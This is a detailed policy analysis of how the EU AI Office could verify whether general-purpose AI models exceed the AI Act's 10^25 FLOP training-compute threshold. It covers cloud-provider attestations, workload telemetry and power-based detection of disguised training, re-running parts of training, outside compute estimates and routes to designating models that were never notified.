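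The Commission could make part of this compulsory without changing who has to answer. Article 53(5) lets it set methods for calculating compute so that companies' documentation is "comparable and verifiable". The Commission could argue that a verifiable calculation based on rented chips must include the cloud provider's usage export and the name of the legal entity that held each account. Parliament or the member states could block the measure within three months, and developers might argue that it goes beyond a calculation method. If the measure stood, every model provider subject to the documentation duty would have to keep this evidence, including those that refused to sign the Code.

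#### Comparing the options

| Option | Needs a new law? | Helps to find undeclared models? | Covers owned hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing duty on cloud providers | Yes | Yes, if the developer rented enough from one provider | No |
| Power to question third parties | Yes | Only after the AI Office suspects someone | Partly, through suppliers' records |
| Code of Practice commitment | No | No | No |

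The power to question third parties is the best option if the aim is to check a figure that a company has declared. It would apply to companies that refuse to cooperate, would affect few innocent customers and has precedents in three EU laws. A standing duty would justify its greater burden only if undeclared models were common, which is hard to establish without the records that the duty would provide. Lawmakers could start with the narrower power and require the Commission to report after two years on how often it had used the power, which companies had refused to answer and how many undeclared models it had found by other means.

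## What a voluntary cloud attestation can prove

A cloud provider with no duty to answer the AI Office can still volunteer a signed statement about the capacity a customer used. What this attestation proves depends on the evidence behind the signature, which could range from a billing total to a re-run of part of the training.

The idea is older than the AI Act. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a way for governments to verify compliance with rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save snapshots of a model's weights, developers would record how they trained the model, and inspectors would compare the two. Heim, Fist and colleagues gave cloud companies the central role in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). Drawing partly on interviews with six of these companies, they concluded that the data cloud companies already collect would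 probably be enough to recognise large-scale training and estimate a customer's compute.

Attestations can be divided into three grades:

| Grade | What it establishes | What the AI Office must trust | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing attestation: a signed total of billed GPU-hours | The most compute the customer could have used on that cloud | The cloud provider's honesty and its search for accounts | Available now |
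| Measurement attestation: adds readings of chip activity, power draw and network traffic | How hard the chips worked, and probably whether they were training | Also the measuring software and the method for recognising training | Partly available; researchers have tested the methods on small systems |
| Verified attestation: adds reports signed by the chips, or a re-run of parts of the training | Which software the chips loaded, or that the recorded training steps took place | The chip maker, any software that counts FLOP, and the completeness of the customer's records | Experimental for runs near the threshold |

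### Billing attestations

To produce a billing attestation, the cloud provider finds all the customer's accounts and adds up their GPU-hours by chip type and period. Customers would find this data difficult or impossible to alter, according to *Governing Through the Cloud*, but they can falsify some identifying details, such as names and addresses.

The search for accounts is therefore the weak point, since an accurate statement can still leave out a subsidiary's account. The cloud provider should search by company registration number, payment source and account administrators, and describe the search in the statement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) goes further, advising verifiers to assume that apparently separate cloud customers may all be working for one actor. That assumption is too suspicious for a routine check under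 the AI Act, but the possibility is a good reason to ask about resellers and contractors.

If a cloud provider attests that a customer's total computing capacity was too low to reach the Act's training-compute threshold, this can show that the customer did not cross the threshold on that cloud. A high total shows only that the customer had enough capacity to cross it.

Cloud providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, which can help show whether machines elsewhere took part in the same run. This should work best when two sites train together, because they have to exchange data constantly. Metering would probably not reveal that a developer did the first half of the training elsewhere and then uploaded the result. The weights of a model with 400 billion parameters take up about 800 gigabytes in 16-bit format, an ordinary upload for a customer of that size.

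### What the statement should contain

A useful attestation would have these fields:

| Field | What to include | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Legal name, registration number, affiliates, resellers and account numbers, with the search method | A subsidiary may hold most of the compute |
| Chips | Exact model and quantity in each period | Peak speed varies between chips |
| Dates | Date of the contract and any amendments; start and end of each rental | The contract helps to show when the customer knew it would cross the threshold |
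| GPU-hours | Separate figures for hours reserved, billed and in use | Reserved chips may sit idle |
| Location | Each data centre, and any heavy traffic with computers elsewhere | Another site may have taken part |
| Measured utilisation | Method, number format, sampling interval and share of hours with data | A chip can be busy without calculating fast |
| Purpose | The customer's description, kept apart from the cloud provider's measurements | The cloud provider may only be repeating what it was told |
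| Exclusions | Accounts, regions and periods left out, and records already deleted | Readers may mistake a gap for zero use |
| Signatory | Name, position, authority to sign and records consulted | The AI Office needs someone to question |
| Auditor | Name, who paid, and which records the auditor tested | A signed summary may contain errors that nobody looked for |

The exclusions field deserves the most attention. Suppose a cloud provider deletes chip measurements after 90 days and writes an attestation in December about a run that lasted from March to October. A statement that "average utilisation was 38%" might then cover only the last few weeks of the run. Utilisation could have been higher or lower before then, and without an entry in the exclusions field, the reader would not know that the earlier data was missing.

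An auditor could compare the total with invoices and payments, and check whether the hours sold to all customers, left idle or used internally add up to what the data centre could supply. A site with 20,000 chips running for 30 days has 14.4 million GPU-hours available. If the provider can account for only 10 million, the auditor should ask about the other 4.4 million before signing.

Like other digital documents sent to the Commission, the attestation must carry a qualified electronic signature. Under Article 14(5) of the European Commission's implementing regulation, the Commission treats a document as not received if it can't verify the signature, although it must give the sender a chance to correct the problem. An American cloud provider should arrange for a qualified signature well before a deadline.

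### Measurement attestations

A checker with only a billing total has to assume a utilisation rate. A cloud provider with the right data can supply a measured rate instead. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, cloud companies generally monitor power and network traffic across a cluster, and some also record the activity of individual chips.

Performance counters, which record the operations a chip carries out, provide the most direct evidence. But detailed profiling can slow the work, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a monitoring method that increased running time by 1,200% to 5,300%. The lighter readings used in that paper cause no measurable slowdown, but the activity reading among them is closer to the share of time a chip was busy than to the number of FLOP it performed.

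A checker who tests a bill against electricity use also needs a measured figure for power draw. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) reports that the highest average for any AI training workload it measured was 7.79 kilowatts per H100 server, compared with the manufacturer's maximum of 10.2. Suppose a customer's eight-chip servers used 8 gigawatt-hours. At the rated maximum, that would be about 6.3 million GPU-hours, or 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. At 7.79 kilowatts, it would be about 8.2 million GPU-hours and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the Act's threshold of 10^25.

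#### Can measurements show that a customer was training?

Researchers have classified AI jobs accurately when nobody tries to hide anything. In 2024, Heim and colleagues reviewed research in which classifiers sorted AI jobs by model design with 95% accuracy, using a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. They cautioned that the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware, and that even a 5% error rate might be too high for reports to a regulator.

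Rahman and Tajdari studied the more relevant question of whether a chip is being used for training. They did 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models and took nine readings every second, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier distinguished training from other uses with 98.2% accuracy. It missed 1.1% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other runs as training.

Error rates like these would be low enough to estimate a customer's total training GPU-hours. If the same rates applied to GPU-hours, a customer with 5 million hours of training and 3 million of serving users would appear to have 5.04 million hours of training. But a customer that spent 8 million hours only serving users would appear to have about 245,000 hours of training, so a small amount of apparent training should not count against a customer.

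Disguised training is harder to recognise. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 families of evasion strategy, each time testing the classifier on a family it had not seen. Average accuracy was 92.2%, but it fell to between 43% and 87% against the most difficult disguises. The hardest case mixed ordinary use of the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. A developer might hide some fine-tuning this way, but could not plausibly hide a large pre-training run, which has to update the whole model.

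Disguising a training run also uses more GPU-hours. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that four evasion strategies reduced training speed by between 28% and 69%. A run that would normally take 7 million GPU-hours would take between 9.7 million and 22.8 million. The customer would have to pay for those hours, so a developer that fooled the classifier would make its bill look more suspicious.

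#### Who controls the measurements?

Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer controls its own programs but not the underlying operating system or hardware. The cloud provider can then take readings that the customer can't change. This assumption may fail when a large customer rents whole machines and installs its own operating system. The AI Office also has to trust the cloud provider, which could invent the readings or replay old ones.

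To get around this, Gargiulo and Kulp tested a sensor that belongs to the auditor and clamps around a chip's power cables. They took 930 five-second recordings of one H200 chip running 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier was 97% accurate on models that were not in its training data. They also disguised training in four ways. A version of the classifier trained on other disguises detected at least 99% of the training in three of the four. For the fourth, diluted LoRA training, it detected only 48% to 88%, but at least 98% once they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power when the model updates its parameters.

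Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the work a customer had declared, such as serving users, and looked for anything different, rather than teaching a detector to recognise training. This method would suit checking a customer's claim that it stopped training on a cluster in July. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the detector caught all 188 hidden episodes of training in the test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, separate monitors on 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, so the cloud provider would need a way to combine the monitors' results.

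The detector also fails if someone tampers with the reference recordings that set its alarm level. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the roughly 28 minutes of recordings, the detector missed one form of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. An auditor would therefore have to supervise the recording.

A power meter for the whole building would be far easier to install than thousands of sensors. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that follows this rhythm as it drifts. It detected at least 96% of training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate when the operator did nothing to hide them. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method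 still detected at least 87% of runs disguised this way over a day.

These results come from simulated power data. The simulation gave 90% of the AI power to one main job, so it is weak evidence about a data centre where a customer rents a tenth of the chips. In small training experiments, the best disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. If this held at full scale, a developer that disguised a 6 × 10^24 FLOP run would use at least 1.16 × 10^25 FLOP, and the extra compute would put the run over the AI Act's threshold.

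#### Training is not the same as countable compute

Even a perfect classifier would not give the total the Act requires. The Commission counts compute used to generate private training data, which looks like ordinary use of a model, and leaves out compute used to train reward models, which looks like any other training.

Suppose a cloud provider correctly reports 5.5 million H100 GPU-hours of training and 3.5 million of other AI work. At 40% utilisation, the training comes to 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the customer spent 3 million of the other hours generating private training data at 25% utilisation, that work adds 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25. The provider's measurements would be correct, but anyone who counted only the "training" hours would wrongly place the model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

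A classifier also cannot determine how many models a customer trained. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that a developer could present the stages of one large run as several unrelated runs. Three models trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each would all fall below the threshold, but one model trained in three stages of that size would exceed it, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A measurement attestation should therefore describe its result as an upper limit, unless the customer's records show which work went into which model.

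### Reports signed by the hardware

Some chips can produce a signed report of the software they loaded at launch. The signature traces back to the chip maker, so neither the customer nor the cloud provider can easily forge the report. These reports are part of "confidential computing", which also encrypts the customer's code and data while the chips process them.

Confidential computing on GPUs now seems to support work spread over several chips in one machine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) described scale as the main limitation because this was not yet possible, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (August 2026) describes a system that also encrypts the links between GPUs in a multi-GPU machine. However, a run near the threshold may use thousands of chips in hundreds of machines, and protecting one machine doesn't show that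 the method works across a whole cluster.

Older hardware is more limited. According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), most widely available protected environments run on CPUs, where full-scale training is often impractical. The paper proposes that GPUs do the heavy calculations and the protected CPU recalculate random samples of them.

A report of which software a chip loaded does not show how many FLOPs the chip performed. It could do so only if the software itself kept a trustworthy count, and the AI Office would need an expert to inspect that software.

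*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips that would issue signed receipts for their work. A developer could add up these receipts to show how much compute went into a model. To prove that it had not crossed a threshold, the developer would account for everything its data centres did and show that the total matched their capacity. In a shared data centre, the cloud provider would have to supply the figures for the other customers.

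The receipts would have to track data from one job to the next. Otherwise, a developer could train a model halfway, feed the result into a new job as "external data" and report only the compute of the second half. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests recording the amount and a digital fingerprint of all incoming data, and estimates that a log of a million sources would need only about 30 megabytes. If it worked, this would also make it possible to trace private training data back to the compute that generated it, which is one of the hardest problems in applying the Commission's rules. But these are designs for future hardware, so the AI Office can't expect such receipts for a model trained in 2026.

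### Re-running parts of the training

A verifier can also test the customer's training records by repeating part of the training. The customer provides its data, code and checkpoints. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps and checks whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. The two won't match exactly, because different chips produce slightly different results.

Repeating the whole run would be far too expensive. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) combines limited re-running with tests that need less compute. One test relies on a model performing better, for a short time, on data it has just been trained on. Each checkpoint should therefore perform better on the data that the developer claims to have used just before it. In experiments with small language models, such as GPT-2, the methods added as little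 as 1.3% to the compute of the original run. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, 1.3% would be about 91,000 H100 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation, or roughly €180,000 at €2 per hour. That is affordable for a disputed case, if the methods work as well on a model hundreds of times larger.

The verifier has to choose the samples after the customer has fixed its records. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer publishes a digital fingerprint of its checkpoints, and a random number generated afterwards determines which segments the verifier repeats. If a developer invented 10% of the segments and the verifier tested 30, the chance of picking at least one invented segment would be about 96%. If it invented only 1%, the chance would be 26%.

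*OVIG* (2026) uses a similar approach, but assumes that the training task is public, which few commercial developers would accept. Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid this problem, because they let someone prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the resources these proofs would need for models with up to 13 billion parameters. However, it measures individual operations on one short text at a time and adds up the results. Proving a full training run would be a much larger task, since a dense model with 13 billion parameters would need about 128 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold.

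#### Proving too little

Most of this research is about developers who claim work they did not do or data they did not use. A company avoiding notification wants instead to hide work it did. Successfully repeating 30 segments shows that the declared training is real, but not that the company declared all of its training.

Records of the whole run can help reveal omitted training. If a developer leaves out a million training steps in the middle, the declared steps can't reproduce the jump between the checkpoints on either side. The easiest place to hide compute is therefore before the first checkpoint. A developer could train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, present the result as a random starting point and declare only the next 6 × 10^24. Choi and colleagues deal with this by having the developer commit, before training, to the random number that generates the starting weights. A developer can't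 add this protection afterwards.

Re-running still does not reveal how the developer made its training data. The verifier can see that the model trained on a trillion tokens of generated text, but not that the developer generated ten trillion and discarded nine. Baker, Kulp and colleagues recommend combining re-runs with an account of all available compute in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). In a check under the Act, the cloud provider's billing total could supply part of that account, and the customer would have to explain any billed hours that the verified training did not use.

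### Why a cloud provider might refuse to sign

Confidentiality is the most obvious obstacle. Cloud companies' privacy policies allow them to share customer records in response to enforceable government requests, but this doesn't cover questions that the AI Office has no power to enforce. A cloud provider that answers such a question without the customer's consent could breach its contract. The consent should be in writing and cover affiliates, the auditor and follow-up questions. Otherwise, the provider may sign a one-page summary and then refuse to explain it.

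Because attestations require the developer's consent, they will be more useful for clearing honest companies than for exposing dishonest ones. A developer that used 6 × 10^24 FLOP and has good records can use an attestation to end an enquiry quickly. A developer with a hidden account will refuse, or commission a statement only from the cloud where its use was low. Clearing honest companies still saves the AI Office time, which it can spend on the companies that refused. A refusal proves nothing by itself, since a company may want to protect its plans, but it is a good reason to ask for invoices and job logs.

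Cloud providers have a financial interest in keeping their largest customers happy. A training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 35 million H100 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation, or €70 million of business at €2 per hour. Some cloud companies also own shares in the developers they would be vouching for. Lies are probably less of a danger than choices that favour the customer, such as searching narrowly for affiliates or using the lowest of several possible utilisation figures. A cloud company that competes with its customer might instead make choices that disadvantage it. The AI Office can limit both kinds of bias by specifying the attestation's fields and asking for the underlying usage export.

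#### Liability for a false statement

A cloud provider that volunteers a false statement faces no fine under the AI Act, but it could face claims for fraud or forgery under national law, or a claim from a customer that relied on the statement. Its liability would depend on the country, the contract and what the signatory knew.

The AI Office can create some liability by asking the model provider for the attestation in an Article 91 request. The model provider then risks a fine if it intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect information, so it has a reason to check the cloud provider's figures. But if the cloud provider made a careless mistake that the model provider could not reasonably have noticed, the Commission probably could not fine either of them.

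A model provider might also submit an attestation late in a case, to defend itself against preliminary findings. Article 7 of the European Commission's implementing regulation requires such information to be correct, complete and not misleading. The model provider may have as little as 21 days to respond to the findings. That could be enough time to get a billing total, but it is unlikely to be enough for an audit or a re-run, so a model provider that expects a dispute should arrange these earlier.

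#### Has any cloud provider given one?

The public record does not show whether any cloud provider has offered or given the AI Office an attestation about a customer's training compute. Press reports and law firms' summaries of the first information requests do not mention one. This is weak evidence that none exists, because a provider could send one in confidence and neither side would have to announce it.

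### Who can see a volunteered statement

A cloud provider can't count on keeping its statement secret from the customer. Under Article 9(2) of the implementing regulation, anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for the Commission's proceedings agrees that the Commission may grant access to them. This covers practically anything a cloud provider sends about a customer's model, because the provider sends it voluntarily.

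The model provider under investigation can request access once the Commission has sent it preliminary findings. Article 8 distinguishes between the company and its outside advisers:

- The company receives all documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets redacted.
- A limited number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole file without redactions, but may not pass its contents to the company.

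In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold all or part of a document even from the outside advisers if the harm to whoever submitted it would outweigh the defence's need to see it.

Redaction would not hide much from the customer, because the Commission would need to rely on the GPU-hours and dates, and a customer would recognise its own rental from those even without the cloud provider's name. The Commission can also reject a claim that information is confidential. It must first give the cloud provider a week to object, and if the provider objects, it can issue a decision setting a date for disclosure.

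Article 8(3) gives the outside advisers access to all documents on the file, which could include a statement that a cloud provider gave during an earlier informal enquiry. The provider could argue that such a statement is not covered, because Article 9(2) refers to documents obtained for proceedings that the Commission has opened, but it would be unwise to rely on this.

This matters little if the customer commissioned the attestation and already has a copy, but it matters more to a cloud provider that wants to contradict a customer's figures. Article 8(10) gives the provider some protection, because the customer may use documents from the file only in those proceedings or related ones under the AI Act. That should prevent the customer from using the statement to sue for breach of contract, but not from switching to another provider.

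The cloud provider should also leave information about other customers out of the statement. If an auditor needs those customers' GPU-hours to check the data centre's total, the provider can show the auditor the detailed figures and give the AI Office only the sum.

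## Finding models that nobody notified

Invoices, job logs and attestations only help once the AI Office knows which company to ask. To find a model that nobody notified, it has to list the models that were probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and compare that list with the notifications it has received. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, a copy of one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, assumes that the AI Office will carry out its own "monitoring activities".

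The AI Office should not expect a matching notification for every model on its list. It can cross out models that are not on the EU market and older ones whose developers have until August 2027 to comply. It also has to group product names by pre-training run and list separately any version that another company has heavily modified.

### Is there a public list?

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The Commission's web page for Article 52 links to its guidelines but not to any such list. When the Commission announced the start of enforcement in July 2026, it published a list of the more than 180 signatories of a code on labelling AI content. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026), which summarises the announcement, mentions no list of models.

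Secondary reports of a list from May 2026 remain unconfirmed. No confirmed figure exists for how many notifications the Commission has received.

Without a public list, only the AI Office can compare the models on the market with the notifications. Competitors, researchers and business customers follow new models closely, and some of them would notice if a model were missing from such a list.

### Where the candidates come from

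Epoch AI has done the best public example of this kind of search. It checked recent releases from leading laboratories, the top of benchmark rankings, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It reviewed all recent releases from seven companies known to have enough chips (Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance). To find lesser-known developers, it looked for any model that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to be above 10^25 FLOP. For Chinese models, it used Chinese rankings and checked any model that beat those known to be just below that threshold.

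Epoch AI found 33 models, from 12 developers, that it believes are above the threshold. Another 22 are probably below it, but Epoch AI could not confidently rule them out. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) had referred to "a handful of companies".

The list stops at models announced by mid-2025. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) says developers announced roughly two models above the threshold each month in 2024. If that rate had continued, the total would have passed 60 by autumn 2026. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

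The published list is almost useless for showing a breach today because nearly all the models on it are old enough to have until 2027 to comply. The AI Office would have to repeat the search for later releases.

It would also have to look harder for obscure models than Epoch AI does. A public database can only include publicly known models, so it may miss a model whose developer sells access to a few business customers and never enters it in a benchmark ranking. Coverage also gets worse further from the frontier. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them met its criteria for a notable model, such as a record benchmark score or many citations. In early 2023, a model at 10^25 was at the frontier. By February 2025, xAI had released Grok-3, which Epoch AI puts at 4.6 × 10^26, or 46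 times the threshold. A new model just above 10^25 may therefore attract little attention.

The AI Office has few people for this work. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes a Commission official as saying that the Office has 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed another 38 for enforcement, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a civil-society organisation, told Soares that the Office should focus on the few companies with the most capable models.

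That makes sense for preventing harm, but it would leave undeclared models from smaller developers almost unwatched. A small staff could run a basic search. Epoch AI runs an automated search for new models every week and aims to add major ones to its database within two weeks of release. The AI Office could start from that database and spend its time on models sold in Europe that it lacks.

### Estimating compute from outside

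The method for estimating training compute depends on what the developer has published. In *Estimation*, Epoch AI prefers the architecture formula, which uses the number of parameters and training tokens. If these are missing, it uses chip-hours and an assumed utilisation, typically 30% to 50% for large runs. For ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, the developer disclosed about 2,500 chip-days on V100s. Epoch AI had to guess that the arithmetic was 16-bit and that utilisation was 30%, which gave an estimate of 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

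An outsider with less information has to make more assumptions. One who knows only the size of a cluster also has to guess the length of the run. The rental price of a chip can be used to convert a reported cost into an estimate of compute. Epoch AI estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large this way, using prices from the French cloud company Scaleway.

If a developer discloses almost nothing, benchmark scores may be the only evidence. Epoch AI takes models whose compute is known and fits an S-shaped curve to their scores on each benchmark. It then reads off the compute that corresponds to the new model's score and takes the median across the benchmarks.

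Each entry in the database has one of three confidence labels, which stand for 90% confidence intervals. They make it possible to work out how far an estimate must be from the threshold before the whole range falls on one side:

| Epoch AI's label | Error range | Whole range above 10^25 if the estimate is over | Whole range below 10^25 if the estimate is under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times either way | 3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
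| Likely | 10 times either way | 10^26 | 10^24 |
| Speculative | 31 times either way | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^23 |

The labels are coarse. "Confident" includes models whose developers published all the relevant figures, and the error for those should be far smaller than a factor of three. But estimates in the other two rows can be too rough to show whether a model is above the threshold. A model with a "likely" estimate of 5 × 10^25, five times the threshold, could still be below it.

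Outside estimates also tend to omit compute that the Act counts. Epoch AI records fine-tuning separately from the main training total, and outsiders can't see how much compute a company used to produce private synthetic data. A model estimated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP from its published parameter and token counts could therefore be over the threshold once that compute is included.

#### An open model

Llama 3.1 405B is a good test because Meta published so much about it. Outsiders with different amounts of information would have reached these estimates:

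| What the outsider knows | How the estimate works | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Only that Meta used 16,384 H100 chips | 60 to 120 days at 30% to 50% utilisation | 2.5 × 10^25 to 8.4 × 10^25 |
| Only benchmark scores | Curves fitted to other models, including smaller Llama 3 models | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| Only benchmark scores | Curves fitted without any Llama 3 model | 4.6 × 10^25 |

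The two benchmark results come from Epoch AI's own test, in which it hid the true compute of known models and tried to estimate it. Every method's estimate for Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold, so the AI Office would have had good grounds to ask about the model even if Meta had published only the size of the cluster.

The same test went badly for models closer to the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the benchmark method estimated 1.5 × 10^25 from its scores. For a smaller Llama 3 model trained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the estimate was 2.0 × 10^25. The method therefore placed both models above the threshold when they were below it. On average, its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.

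#### A closed model

Anthropic did not publish the parameter count, training tokens or chip-hours of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so Epoch AI estimated its training compute from company comments suggesting that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". The estimate is 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. The top of that range is about nine times the bottom, whereas the pre-training figure for Llama has almost no uncertainty.

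Whether the bottom of that range exceeds the threshold depends on the assumed GPU price and utilisation. At $2 per H100 GPU-hour and 40% utilisation, $20 million pays for 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP and $90 million for 6.4 × 10^25. But at $3 per hour and 30% utilisation, $20 million pays for only about 7 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. It is also unclear whether such a remark about cost includes data generation and fine-tuning, which count towards the threshold, or failed experiments, which do not.

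Epoch AI gives no training compute figure for some closed models. It included OpenAI's o1 and o3 because they were probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, and because OpenAI had enough chips for a run of that size. It did not use benchmark scores for these "reasoning" models, because they do extra computation when answering and may therefore score higher than their training compute would suggest. Video models have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared their output quality with that of Meta's Movie Gen, whose training compute is slightly below 10^25. It judged OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 to be over the threshold because users preferred them and both companies had the necessary hardware.

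Benchmark estimates also become less reliable over time, because developers learn to get the same performance from less compute. Epoch AI cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. A model that matches a two-year-old rival trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP might therefore have needed only 7 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP. An AI Office that relied on old curves would suspect many efficient models well below the threshold.

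None of this matters much if the estimate is used only to justify sending an information request, which a developer has to answer even if its model has no systemic-risk status, but a fine would need much better evidence than a benchmark curve.

### Tips from insiders and customers

People who worked on a training run know things that no leaderboard can show. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels that the AI Office has opened, but only the whistleblower tool is well suited to undeclared compute:

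| Channel | Who can use it | Anonymous? | Use for finding a missing notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to a model provider, or to the provider of an AI system that the AI Office supervises | Yes | Good, if the person knows about the training run |
| Downstream complaints | Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model | No | Limited, because they rarely know how the developer trained it |
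| General complaints tool | Any person or organisation | No | Poor, because it covers AI systems and not the duties of model providers |

The whistleblower tool has a secure inbox where the AI Office can ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is. This is important for technical claims because the AI Office can do little with a claim like "My employer trained an enormous model". It could act on the model's name, the number and type of chips, the dates and the legal entity that rented the chips.

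Help Net Security says the tool is for engineers, contractors and compliance staff, among others. A cloud provider's employee who manages a developer's account arguably also has a professional connection to that developer. If the AI Office accepts this, it could use the tool to get information from cloud providers' employees without the customer's consent. But employees would take a considerable risk by disclosing a customer's records, particularly outside the EU, and the AI Office can hardly base a screening system on their willingness to do so.

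A downstream company has less evidence. It can see how well the model performs and what access costs, and it may receive some technical documentation. It also has to sign its complaint, which is awkward if its product depends on the model. According to Help Net Security, the complaint channel for downstream companies covers breaches of Articles 53 to 55, but the duty to notify is in Article 52. A company could get around this by complaining that the developer has not carried out the risk evaluations required by Article 55. The AI Office would then have to decide whether the model has systemic risk to deal with the complaint.

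### Alerts from the scientific panel

The 60 independent experts on the scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model that should possibly have systemic-risk status. The word "possibly" in recital 113 suggests the panel does not need to prove that a model is above the threshold. An alert could reasonably rest on an outside estimate like those above if it explains the assumptions.

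To have the Commission request information from a model provider, the panel must follow the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 15 Request for assistance of the AI Office* (2025), part of the implementing rules for the panel. The rapporteur, the expert in charge of a task, needs authorisation from at least a third of the members (20 of the 60). The rapporteur must also show that a refusal would prevent the panel from doing its task and that the request is limited to what is necessary.

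A short request is most likely to meet these conditions. If a model's published size suggests 9 × 10^24 FLOP but its performance suggests much more, the panel could ask for the number of training tokens, the total chip-hours and the compute used for private data. The panel would struggle to justify demanding every invoice at that stage.

Getting 20 experts to agree will take time, and the AI Office can send the same request without them. The panel will probably help most by noticing something the Office's staff missed. For example, an expert who studies video models may recognise that a little-known product could not have reached its quality without a very large training run.

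### Designation without a notification

If the Commission finds a model that nobody notified, it has two ways to designate it as having systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines explain when each applies and when the model provider's duties begin:

| | Article 52(1) | Article 52(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | The provider failed to notify a model that met the requirement | The model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models |
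| Must the Commission show that compute was above 10^25? | At present yes, except for some modified models | No |
| Start of the extra duties | When the model met the requirement | When the provider learns of the decision |
| Fine for failing to notify | Possible | No, unless the provider also had a duty to notify |
| Request for reassessment | Not under Article 52(5) | After six months, with new reasons |

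Under Article 52(4), the Commission can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert. It has to use the criteria in Annex XIII, and some of them are much easier to check from outside than training compute:

| Annex XIII criterion | What the AI Office can learn without the provider's help |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Exact for open models, usually unknown for closed ones |
| Quality or size of the training data | Seldom more than a rough idea |
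| Training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy | A rough estimate |
| Types of input and output, compared with the state of the art | Most of it, from the product itself |
| Benchmark results, autonomy, adaptability and access to tools | A good deal, by testing the released model |
| Reach in the EU, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users | Only what the company advertises |
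| Number of registered end-users | Only what the company advertises |

The European Commission says in an FAQ that a model's level of autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive". A model that can plan and carry out long tasks on a computer might therefore qualify as a systemic-risk model even if its training compute was modest.

#### Does this make the exact count less important?

The case for looking beyond compute figures is strongest for efficient models. A developer that uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that performs as well as the market leaders has no duty to notify, and even an accurate compute figure would not change this. The Commission can still designate the model based on tests and its number of users.

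Designation could also settle a dispute over a compute estimate close to the threshold. If one estimate is 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another is 1.2 × 10^25, the Commission could use Article 52(4) to designate the model based on its capabilities instead of examining job logs, which could take months.

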